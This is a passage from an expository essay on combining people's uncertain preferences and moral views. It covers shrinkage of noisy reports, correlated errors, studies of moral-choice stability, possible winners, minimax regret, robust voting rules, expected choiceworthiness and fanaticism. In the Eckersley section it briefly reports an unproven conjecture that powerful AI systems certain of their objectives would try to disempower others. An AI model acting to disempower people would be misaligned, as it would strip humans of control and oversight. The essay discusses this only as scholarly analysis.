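| X | 3 | 4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Y | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 |

We should choose Y even though X looks twice as good. This could happen on a website where people compare ideas for improving a city, if X is a new idea that only a few people have rated. If we had measured X and Y equally well, both estimates would shrink by the same proportion and X would stay ahead.

The reversal also depends on how much we think true values vary. X wins if their variance is above 3.5 instead of 1, because a true value near 3 is then less surprising. Someone who wants X to win could therefore argue for a wider prior distribution. We can limit this by fixing the prior in advance or estimating it from other options we have measured well.

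Shrinkage is compatible with adding up expected utilities. If a person's probability distribution already reflects everything we know about the noise, its average is the shrunken estimate, and we shouldn't shrink it again. But it is a mistake to treat a raw report as that average.

A more serious concern is that shrinking each person's report towards the population's average systematically underestimates how much someone cares if they really do care far more than most, even though it reduces our errors overall. In the kindergarten example, an observer who expected every child to gain about as much as the others might treat the dying child's enormous reported gain as a measurement error. An extreme report can be a mistake, but it can also come from the person with the most at stake, so it is worth investigating before we shrink it.

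### Errors that people share

Averaging and maximum-likelihood voting both work because different people's errors tend to cancel out, which requires the errors to be independent and centred on the truth. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka call independence unrealistic when voters are connected to one another, because social interactions make their votes correlated.

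Even weak correlation between people's errors severely limits the value of a large sample. If every pair of people's errors has a correlation of 0.05, averaging 1,000 people is only about as precise as averaging 20 people whose errors are independent. Averaging a million people is hardly better, because the shared part of their errors doesn't average out.

When an error shifts everyone's reports in the same direction, surveying more people can make the group more likely to choose wrongly. Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.3 units on average, but the survey's wording lowers everyone's reported lead for A by 0.5 units. Each report also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 people, the average report still favours A about 34% of the time, because the random errors happen to offset the shift. With 10,000 people, the random errors mostly average out but the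 shift remains, so the average report favours A in only about one in 30,000 surveys.

The same is true of Condorcet's majority. If each voter is right with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55, a majority of 1,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong.

A shared bias does no harm if it raises every option's score equally, because the gaps between options stay the same, but it can change the result if it favours particular options. For example, all the councillors voting on the wetland might have read the same one-sided report, or the survey might always describe draining the wetland first. Pivato cites ample evidence that people's beliefs about their own happiness contain systematic biases as well as random errors, but his theorem assumes errors that average to zero. To detect such biases, we have to vary the wording, the order and the information people receive, or compare their answers with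 how they feel after living with the result, because asking more people the same question would only repeat the bias.

### Asking the same moral question again

If people's stated moral values are noisy measurements, the same person should sometimes answer the same question differently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had waited. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. The study repeated six pairs of patients in every session and randomized the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the features.

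The larger of their two studies has usable data from 52 people. On three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, people gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. This measure can make answers sound more stable than they are. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 86% of the time, there is a 24% chance that any two of their answers to it will differ. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

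Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual ones. Their answers were less stable when the two patients scored similarly under the priorities that the researchers inferred from the participant's other choices. We would expect this pattern if people perceive each patient's claim with some random error, but also if they were indifferent between the two patients and simply picked one.

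Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person predicted the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of different people. People therefore seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with each other. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices, since even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule predicted the same choice for only 89% of pairs.

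A year later, the larger study *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) again used questions about kidney patients. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Their answers to repeated questions varied 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is not just random noise, because people were less stable on choices they found difficult and when they considered more features. But random noise would also reverse close decisions more often than easy ones. Their more relevant evidence is that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which shouldn't happen if each session adds fresh noise to fixed values. But this correlation was weak (−0.12), and the study lasted no more than two weeks.

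Some of the more consistent participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. If they were getting tired, their earlier answers are better evidence of their values, but if they were working out what they thought, their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Someone who hasn't yet formed a view may have no stable values to estimate.

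Over longer periods, people's answers can vary a great deal while the average stays almost the same. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines answers that the same people in 3,712 American households gave in 2007 and 2009 to a question about their willingness to take financial risks. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer on the four-point scale than they had in 2007, but the average moved only from 1.72 to 1.83. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. If people's true attitudes hadn't changed, this would suggest shrinking each person's answer about halfway towards the average. But the 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some of the changes were probably real.

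These studies measure how much people's answers vary, but they can't show whether the answers are centred on the truth. Someone who misreads a question the same way every time will look reliable.

### Estimating a million people's values

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that applied this approach to answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asked what a self-driving car should do when every available action would kill someone. From each visitor's choices, the system estimated how much weight that person gave to features such as the number and ages of the people who would die. It then averaged these weights into a single model that could choose between actions in dilemmas nobody had voted on.

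The system thus assumed that each person had a separate set of values, and it estimated each set before combining the estimates. Keswani and colleagues found some support for modelling people separately, since their models of individual participants predicted choices better than a single model trained on everyone's answers. But a session on the Moral Machine contained only 13 dilemmas, far too few to estimate one person's weights precisely. The system relied on the errors cancelling out across its many respondents.

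The size of a person's estimated weights also depends on how consistently they answer, for the same reason that we can't separate β from utility in the Plackett-Luce model. If two people have the same priorities, the one who answers more consistently gets larger weights and so has more effect on the average. Visitors also had to choose one group to save, so someone who thought the car should choose at random couldn't say so, and adding more visitors would not have revealed that view.

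## Choosing what holds up across the possible values

To estimate people's values from noisy answers, we need some idea of what the noise is like. If a survey may be biased and nobody knows in which direction, the right figure for Person 1 could be 0.35 or 0.75 instead of 0.55. A cautious organiser can ignore the probabilities and just list the values each person might have. The organiser then looks for a choice that the group could defend whichever of those values turn out to be right.

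### Possible and necessary winners

Konczak and Lang introduced the terms "possible winner" and "necessary winner" in 2005. A possible winner is an option that wins under at least one way of filling in what we don't know about people's rankings. A necessary winner wins under every way of filling it in. In the A/B example, A wins a majority vote if Persons 1 and 2 both turn out to prefer it, and B wins otherwise, so both options are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. The same is true if we add up gains, because A has the higher total unless Persons 1 and 2 both prefer B.

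A single answer can be enough to produce a necessary winner. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example with three voters. The first has said only that X is their favourite, the second has said only that they prefer Y to X, and the third has given the full ranking Z-X-Y. There are six ways to complete these ballots. X is the Condorcet winner in two of them, Z is the winner in three, and the last has a cycle. If the second voter adds that they prefer X to Z, only two completions remain, and X is the Condorcet winner in both, so we don't need to ask how the first voter ranks Y against Z.

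With many options, checking every completion one by one would take far too long. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, set out which rules allow a shortcut:

| Rule | Finding possible winners | Finding necessary winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Easy |
| Copeland | Hard | Hard |
| Single transferable vote | Hard | Hard |

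"Easy" means that an efficient method exists. "Hard" means that the problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete, so nobody expects to find one.

The two problems can differ in difficulty, as they do under the Borda rule. To check whether X is a necessary winner, we can take its rivals one at a time and complete every ballot in the way that most helps that rival against X. If no rival beats X, X always wins. But to show that X is a possible winner, we need a single set of completed ballots in which no rival beats X, and moving one rival down a ballot moves another up. This is hard even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs of options undecided. If the number of options is small and fixed, every problem in the table becomes easy.

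The problem can also be easier when preferences have a simple structure. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) studies voters who have positions on a left-right line and prefer the candidates closest to them. Only a range is known for each voter's position. The paper gives an efficient method for finding possible winners under rules that give points to a fixed number of top places, as the Eurovision Song Contest does. The problem can become hard again if voters have different weights, or if their positions concern two issues instead of one.

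The concepts of possible and necessary winners are useful only if we can rule out some rankings. Lang notes that when a lot of information is missing, almost every option is typically a possible winner. Under the Plackett-Luce model, every ranking has a nonzero probability, so everyone might rank any given option first. Every option is then a possible winner, and none is a necessary one.

### Minimising the largest regret

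A group that has to act needs some way to choose among the possible winners. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, propose a rule called minimax regret. We find the largest regret each option could have, meaning its biggest possible shortfall from the best score, and choose the option for which this is smallest. For total gains in the A/B example, the regrets are:

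| Persons 1 and 2 | Regret from choosing A | Regret from choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0 | 18 |
| One prefers A, the other B | 0 | 7 |
| Both prefer B | 4 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 4 | 18 |

Minimax regret picks A without using the probabilities. But if we count votes instead of gains, it picks B, because A could fall three votes short of B, while B could fall at most one vote short of A. The rule doesn't settle whether the size of people's gains should count.

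Another cautious rule judges each option by its lowest possible total, and it favoured B by 2 to 0. That result depends on where we set the zero on each person's scale, and we set it at whichever option the person turned out to like less. Regret depends only on the gaps between options, so we don't have to know where zero is.

However, regret also depends on which other options are available. If someone adds an option C, whose total is 23 if Persons 1 and 2 both prefer B and zero otherwise, the largest regrets become 23 for A, 19 for B and 20 for C. The rule then switches from A to B, although nobody has learned anything new about A or B.

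The rule can even choose an option that has no chance of winning. In one of Lu and Boutilier's examples, five voters each approve of their top two options. One approves of X and Y, and another of Y and Z. The other three each put X or Z first, and we know that none of them approves of Y. So Y will get two approvals and can't win, because either X or Z will get at least three. But X might get only one approval while Z gets four, or the reverse. Choosing X or Z could therefore leave the group three approvals short of the best option, while choosing Y can leave it at most two short. Lu and Boutilier see no problem with choosing Y, and if the group wants to avoid a bad mistake, later complaints that X or Z would have been better are a minor drawback.

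Regret can also help decide whom to ask next. Lu and Boutilier's method takes the option whose largest possible regret is currently the smallest, finds the rival that could beat it by the most, and picks the person and question with the greatest potential to narrow that gap. In the A/B example, A can lose only if Persons 1 and 2 both prefer B, so we have no reason to ask Person 3 anything. If we ask Person 1 and the answer is A, then A has the higher total whatever Person 2 thinks, and we can stop. If the answer is B, we need to ask Person 2 as well.

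Lu and Boutilier tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and on 3,662 ballots ranking 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency in 2002. With the sushi rankings, it identified the Borda winner with certainty after about 12 comparisons per person. Choosing questions at random took about 21, and learning everyone's full ranking would take 25. With the Irish ballots, the figures were 19, 31 and 33. An approximate answer took far fewer comparisons. After about six per Irish voter, the largest possible regret had fallen to 18% of its starting value. Random questions took about 24 per voter to reach that level.

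In these tests, every answer came from a complete ranking, so nobody made a mistake or felt torn. Real answers are less reliable, as the kidney studies showed, so a single answer can't safely rule out a ranking. In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020), Lu and Boutilier also distinguish missing information from incomparable preferences. If someone is torn, there may be no complete ranking for the questions to uncover.

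### Voting rules that are robust to any distribution

We can also use minimax regret to choose a voting rule. *Decision Aggregation Under Quantal Response* considers experts who each have private evidence about a fact but choose with some randomness. It finds that majority voting has the lowest worst-case regret if their choices are random enough.

In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) set a more modest standard for votes between two options. They define a person's responsiveness as the probability that the group's choice matches that person's preference. They compare each voting rule with its inverse, which always chooses the other option. Each person's responsiveness under the rule and under its inverse adds up to 1, so if nobody's responsiveness under the rule is above one-half, the inverse would serve everyone at least as well.

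Suppose nine people adopt a change only if at least six of them want it. If exactly five want it, the change fails. If every group of five is equally likely to be the group that wants it, each person has a 4/9 chance of getting their way. They would have a 5/9 chance under the inverse rule, which adopts the change whenever the original rule rejects it and rejects it whenever the original adopts it.

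We may not know which distribution of preferences is right, but we can specify a set P of distributions that might be right. P must be convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members. A rule is P-robust if, under every distribution in P, at least one person's responsiveness is above one-half.

Nakada and colleagues prove that a rule is P-robust exactly when one set of non-negative weights makes the weighted average of people's responsiveness greater than one-half under every distribution in P. If P contains all possible distributions, the robust rules are the weighted majority rules without ties, under which the people who get their way always have more total weight than the people who don't.

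One half of the proof is short. If the people who get their way outweigh those who don't for every possible set of votes, they also outweigh them on average, whatever the probabilities. The weighted average of responsiveness is then above one-half, so at least one person's responsiveness is too.

For the other half, we draw a grid with a row for each person and a column for each possible set of votes. We write +1 where the person gets their way and −1 where they don't. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that exactly one of these is possible:

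- We can give the rows non-negative weights so that every column has a positive total.
- We can give the columns probabilities so that every row has an average of zero or less.

A row average of zero or less means a responsiveness of one-half or less, so the rule wouldn't be robust if such probabilities existed. The row weights must therefore exist for a robust rule. A positive total in every column means the people who get their way always have more total weight than those who don't, which makes the rule a weighted majority rule without ties. For a smaller set P, the columns are the distributions at the corners of P, and the entries are averages.

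Simple majority rule passes this test if the number of people is odd. If it is even, votes can tie, and no deterministic rule that treats everyone alike is robust against all distributions. A casting vote, like the one in the US Senate, solves this by giving one person slightly more influence. If ties preserve the status quo instead, as in the British House of Commons, we can be sure only that someone's responsiveness is at least one-half.

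The theorem covers only two options and doesn't determine the weights. Even a dictatorship passes, since it is a weighted majority rule in which one person has all the weight. Responsiveness also doesn't measure how much people gain from getting their way. Most importantly for uncertain profiles, the theorem applies only if people have made up their minds by the time they vote. Majority rule is robust for the three people in the A/B example, but that doesn't settle what they should choose while Persons 1 and 2 are still unsure.

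### Leaving some options unranked

A group can leave two options unranked when its members' possible values conflict. The result is a partial order, or a ranking with gaps. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, shows that when Arrow's theorem is extended to allow such gaps, power belongs to an oligarchy, which may be anything from one person to the whole group. Society prefers one option to another if all the oligarchs do, and leaves the pair unranked if any two of them have opposite preferences. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* also extends Arrow's impossibility result to incomplete rankings under certain conditions.

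If everyone is in the oligarchy, a single dissenter can prevent a ranking. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) offers a less demanding approach, which includes a comparison in the collective ranking only if a chosen share of the judges support it and leaves the other comparisons open.

An organiser could also leave too few gaps in the group's ranking by ignoring some of the values people might have. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's theorem allows this because it doesn't determine which weighted sums of people's possible utilities the group must keep. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) add the unanimity principle that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, the group mustn't either. They prove that the group must then keep at least one weighted sum for every combination of people's possible utility functions. The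 proof assumes that there is a pair of outcomes that all these functions rank the same way.

In the A/B example, Persons 1 and 2 can't say that A is at least as good as B, and Person 3 prefers B. The principle therefore forbids the group from ranking A at least as high as B, no matter how large A's possible gains are.

### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

A group's values may conflict even if we know exactly what they are. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) proposes leaving the objective uncertain in such cases. His examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

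Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is a simple case. World 1 contains a million very happy people. World 2 contains the same million, just as happy, and another million who are less happy but whose lives are well worth living. World 3 contains two million people who are all equally happy, and slightly happier than the average person in World 2. Many people are inclined to accept three principles that imply:

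- World 2 is at least as good as World 1.
- World 3 is better than World 2.
- World 1 is better than World 3.

No complete ranking can satisfy all three. Leaving only one comparison open doesn't help, because the other two settle it. If World 3 is better than World 2, and World 2 is at least as good as World 1, then World 3 is better than World 1. Eckersley proves that in any cycle of this kind, we have to leave at least two comparisons open.

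The objective could instead be a probability distribution over complete rankings. Let *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities of violating each of the three principles. The first two both hold with probability at least 1 − *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>, and whenever they do, the ranking violates the third. So

*v*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1 − *v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>2</sub>.

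If the first two each fail with probability 0.2, for example, the third fails with probability at least 0.6. The highest of the three probabilities is as low as possible when they all equal the same value *v*. Then *v* = 1 − 2*v*, so *v* = 1/3. We can achieve this by giving equal probability to the rankings 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2, each of which violates one principle. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle, as do the three rankings to which the undecided person gives one-third credence each.

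If *n* principles form a cycle, every complete ranking violates at least one of them. Their violation probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is 1/*n* or more.

The bound doesn't show that we should spread our doubts evenly, because it also allows someone who is sure that one principle is wrong to give that principle a violation probability of 1 and the others 0. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to adopt such a view explicitly while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about which principle to give up. The bound is also weak for long cycles, since with 20 principles, each could still hold with probability 0.95.

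Eckersley concludes that AI systems shouldn't use completely ordered objectives when they make high-stakes decisions. He also conjectures that powerful AI systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives would try to disempower only agents that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. Much would depend on how a system handled its uncertainty, since a system that maximised the average of its possible objectives and couldn't learn more would act just like one that was certain of that average.

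### The costs of caution

A group that acts only when the same action is best under all the possible values may never act. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a similar problem with uncertain beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion ranks one policy above another only if the first is better under every plausible belief, so it leaves some policies unranked.

Even an incomplete ranking can rule out options, though. If D is worse than A under every possible set of values, the group can drop D without knowing any probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) also find a restricted version of the Pareto principle, for people with imprecise beliefs, that "always provides minimal guidance". Ruling out options may shorten a long list, but the group may still be unable to choose between the last two.

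Minimax regret always gives an answer, but a remote possibility can determine that answer. Suppose we can't rule out that Person 3 would gain 100 units from B instead of 2. A's largest regret then rises from 4 to 102, so the rule switches to B, even if the chance of such a large gain is only one in a thousand. A chance that small would reduce A's lead in expected total utility only from 8.1 to about 8.0.

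We could exclude very unlikely values, but to do that we need at least rough probabilities. A reasonable compromise is to consider a range of probabilities, much as Nakada and colleagues do with the set P. If Persons 1 and 2 each prefer A with probability *q*, A's lead in expected total utility is

2(10*q* − (1 − *q*)) − 2 = 22*q* − 4.

This is positive if *q* is above about 0.18. Someone who distrusts the figure of 0.55 can still defend A if they are confident that the true figure is above 0.18. Under the fractional count, B wins unless *q* is above 0.75. Both results hold for any *q* between about 0.18 and 0.75, so a better estimate of *q* probably wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two methods. We would still have to decide whether the size of people's gains should count.

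Putting off a decision is also a choice, because while the council waits, the wetland stays undrained, as some councillors wanted. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for human supervision and doing more research among the possible responses when an objective gives no clear answer, but considers none of them ideal. He also accepts that a system with an uncertain objective will sometimes violate a principle, if only by inaction.

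We can deal with this by treating delay as one of the options and weighing its downsides against what the group might learn. With the original probabilities in the A/B example, learning what Persons 1 and 2 prefer would change the choice from A to B only if both preferred B. This has a probability of 0.2025, and the switch would gain 4 units, so learning their preferences would gain 0.81 units on average. Delay isn't worthwhile if it loses more than that.

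Waiting is more valuable when only one of the options is reversible. If the council leaves the wetland alone now, it can still drain it next year, but if it drains the wetland now, it may be unable to restore it. If the councillors are permanently torn, however, they will have the same doubts next year, and each delay will favour those who want to keep the wetland.

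## Whether to settle each person's moral uncertainty before combining people

When councillors are uncertain, the council can ask each of them to settle on a view and then count the votes, or it can merge everyone's credences into one set and decide as a single uncertain person would. The two methods can lead to different decisions. In the A/B example, if each person votes for whichever option they are more likely to prefer, A wins by two votes to one. If the group averages everyone's probabilities first, it gets 0.37 for A and 0.63 for B, so it chooses B.

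Whether the order matters depends on how people turn their credences in moral theories into a decision, and philosophers have proposed many ways of doing this.

### Favourite theories and expected choiceworthiness

The simplest way to settle a person's moral uncertainty is to follow the theory in which they have the most credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain that the result then depends on how finely we distinguish between theories, which it shouldn't. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version has only 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite theory, and this person would have to act on it even when all ten versions of utilitarianism condemn the act.

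Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible avoids this, because the ten versions count together whenever they agree. In another of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing her dinner and has credence in four views:

| View | Credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
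| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Under Kira's favourite theory, she should order the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Her favourite option, meaning the one most likely to be permissible, is the linguine, at 50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. But neither method accounts for how much is at stake. If only human welfare matters, Kira loses a little pleasure by ordering the curry, whereas ordering the pie is a serious wrong on the other views.

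Maximising expected choiceworthiness does consider the stakes, and would probably recommend the curry. We multiply each theory's score for an option by the person's credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a numerical example. Susan, a doctor, can use a drug to cure either a human patient, Greg, or two chimpanzees. She can also split the drug between them, which would restore Greg to 99% of full health and each chimpanzee to 50%. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or to matter as much as a human's.

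| Option | No value (50%) | Same value as a human's (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Greg | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split the drug | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| All to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

(MacAskill's table gives curing Greg a value of 0 on the second view. This looks like a slip, since Greg's health counts on both views, but splitting the drug wins either way.) Susan knows that splitting the drug isn't the best option, but it is nearly the best on both views, and any other option risks a serious wrong. A rule that always follows one theory can never recommend splitting the drug, because another option is better on each view.

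MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that we should treat moral doubts like any other doubts. Even if moral truths are necessary, we can assign them probabilities, as we do with mathematical truths we haven't worked out. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π, for example, should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The book also gives the example of Sophie, who is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral doubts needed different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

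### Theories without a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness needs scores that we can compare between theories, and some theories don't provide scores. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, Kant ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no answer to how much worse. For theories like this, MacAskill proposed treating each theory as a voter, weighting its ballot by the person's credence in it, and using the Borda rule to pick the winner.

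MacAskill and colleagues describe a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial or acquit.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

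Julia would convict if she followed the theory she finds most credible or chose the option she thinks most likely to be best, though she has 65% credence in theories that rank convicting last. A retrial has the highest weighted Borda score, at 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquitting and 0.70 for convicting, and is also the Condorcet winner. MacAskill preferred the Borda rule because, under Condorcet methods, becoming more confident in a theory can make its top-ranked option lose.

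Christian Tarsney objects in *Normative Uncertainty and Social Choice* (2019) that the Borda rule's equal steps give these theories a scale they don't have, and that the result depends on how we divide up the options. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in a theory that ranks A-B-C and 0.3 in one that ranks B-C-A. A wins by 1.4 points to 1.3. If we split C into two versions that are tied in both theories, such as signing a form in blue or black ink, B wins by 2.3 to 2.1.

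MacAskill replies by giving each option a size, so that the two versions of C each count as half an option. This restores A's lead. But Tarsney doubts that options can be measured in any natural way without making the choice depend on irrelevant details. His alternative, the uncovered set, uses pairwise comparisons. Option X covers option Y if X beats Y, X beats everything Y beats, and X loses only to options that also beat Y. We may choose any option that nothing covers. For Julia, that leaves only the retrial. The rule needs no measure of size, but it sometimes doesn't settle the choice, because in a three-way cycle it leaves all three options.

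Other theories do have scores, but on scales that we can't compare. Newberry and Ord report that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered several ways to put these scores on a common scale, and found the most promising to be variance voting, which gives every theory's scores the same variance before weighting them by credence. This stops a theory from gaining influence just because its numbers are bigger, but it also ignores the possibility that a decision really matters more on one theory than on another. And because the variance depends on which options are available, adding an option can change how the others compare.

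### Negotiation between theories

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, consider a choice between three laws and having no law:

| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moral view | Disastrous | Acceptable | Excellent | Disastrous |
| Second moral view | Disastrous | Acceptable | Disastrous | Excellent |

They say that if we have about 50% credence in each view, maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably recommend Law 1. That depends on how good an acceptable law is. If a disastrous law scores 0 and an excellent one 100, Law 1 has to score above 50 to be chosen. If it scores 40, the rule prefers a law that one of the views considers a disaster. Newberry and Ord make the same complaint more generally, saying that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to pick extremes and often misses compromises.

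Bargaining approaches, such as the one developed by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, treat the theories as if they were negotiating. In the best-known solution, due to John Nash, we take each theory's gain over what it would get if the talks broke down, raise it to the power of our credence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest product. If a breakdown means no law, Law 1 scores 40<sup>0.5</sup> × 40<sup>0.5</sup> = 40, and Laws 2 and 3 score 0. But if a breakdown means tossing a coin between Laws 2 and 3, its expected value is 50 on each theory, compared with 40 for Law 1, so Law 1 is ruled out. The answer therefore depends on what we think would happen in a breakdown.

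Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament, an idea they credit to Nick Bostrom. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes across decisions and suggest compromises, and then each votes for one option. They negotiate believing that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of drawing an option that hardly anyone supports. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed never to discover this, as real politicians soon would.

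For Kira, the parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates for the four views. Nobody objects strongly to the curry, and 60 delegates object strongly to the pork pie, so Newberry and Ord expect a deal on the curry. They can't prove this, because the proposal includes no theory of how the negotiations would go. The parliament can also produce Condorcet cycles when it considers options in pairs. A person who follows it one decision at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Putting all of one's future decisions to a single session would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

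### Fanaticism

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough, which is the opposite weakness to that of the favourite-theory approach. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. One person is lying in plain sight in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left.

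| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that tells it to go left.

Szabo and colleagues formalise this worry. They call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add new theories with a total credence of at most *k* that determine the ranking by themselves. That is, the rule ranks the options as if it considered only the new theories, and the remaining theories alone would have produced a different ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero. The same is true of judging each option by its lowest score under any theory, a rule that ignores credences.

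Newberry and Ord offer two alternatives. The first discards the most extreme scores for each option, up to a total credence of *k* at each end, and averages the rest. This prevents theories with a total credence of *k* or less from dominating the result, but not theories with more than that. If the robot discards up to 10% at each end, it ignores deontology and goes left. The second compares the options' median scores, weighted by credence, and isn't fanatical for any *k* below one-half. However, any theory with more than half of the credence then determines the result, so someone who is 51% sure that animals don't matter would ignore them. Newberry and Ord cite a proof by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, too timid, or intransitive.

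### When the order matters

Suppose person *i* has credence *c*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) in theory *t*, which gives option *x* a score of *t*(*x*). If we work out each person's expected score for *x* and add up the *n* people, we get

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) *t*(*x*) = *n* Σ<sub>t</sub> *c̄*(*t*) *t*(*x*),

where *c̄*(*t*) is the group's average credence in *t*. The left side settles each person's doubts first. The right side pools the credences and decides once. The two are always equal, so a group that adds up comparable scores doesn't have to choose an order. In the A/B example, A leads by 8.1 in total if we start with each person, and by 2.7 per person if we pool first, which is the same result.

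The order starts to matter when we replace a person's scores with something less informative, such as a vote. Suppose Person 3 would gain 20 units from B instead of 2. If each person votes for the option that maximises their expected gain, A still wins by two votes to one, although B's total is now higher by 9.9. Each person took account of the stakes when deciding how to vote, but the votes record only which option they prefer, not by how much.

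For the original A/B example, four rules give these results:

| Rule | Settle each person first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier preference | A, by 2 votes to 1 | B, by 0.63 to 0.37 |
| Expected gains | A, by 8.1 in total | A, by 2.7 per person |
| Equal variance | A, by 2 people to 1 | B, by 0.63 to 0.37 |
| Highest median | A, by 10 to 0 | B, by 1 to 0 |

With only two options, giving scores the same variance makes every gap between the options the same size. If we do this to each person's expected scores, we again get one person, one vote. If we do it to each theory's scores before averaging, we get the fractional count. The medians reverse because Persons 1 and 2 each give A a median value of 10, but in the pooled distribution A is worth nothing with probability 0.63, so its median there is 0. Medians protect against fanaticism, but they make the result depend on whether we settle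 each person's uncertainty before combining people.

With the Borda rule, settling each person's uncertainty first makes no difference to the result if we then add up everyone's credence-weighted scores, because those scores are averages too. It can change the result if each person turns their scores into a single ranking before we combine them.

The split-theory problem also arises when a group pools its members' credences. Suppose the group follows the theory with the highest average credence. If all views that favour B count as one theory, that theory has 0.63 and B wins. But Persons 1 and 2 think B might be better by 1 unit, while Person 3 thinks it is better by 2. If these count as two theories, they have 0.30 and 0.33, and the theory that favours A wins with 0.37.

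### Whose credences should a government use?

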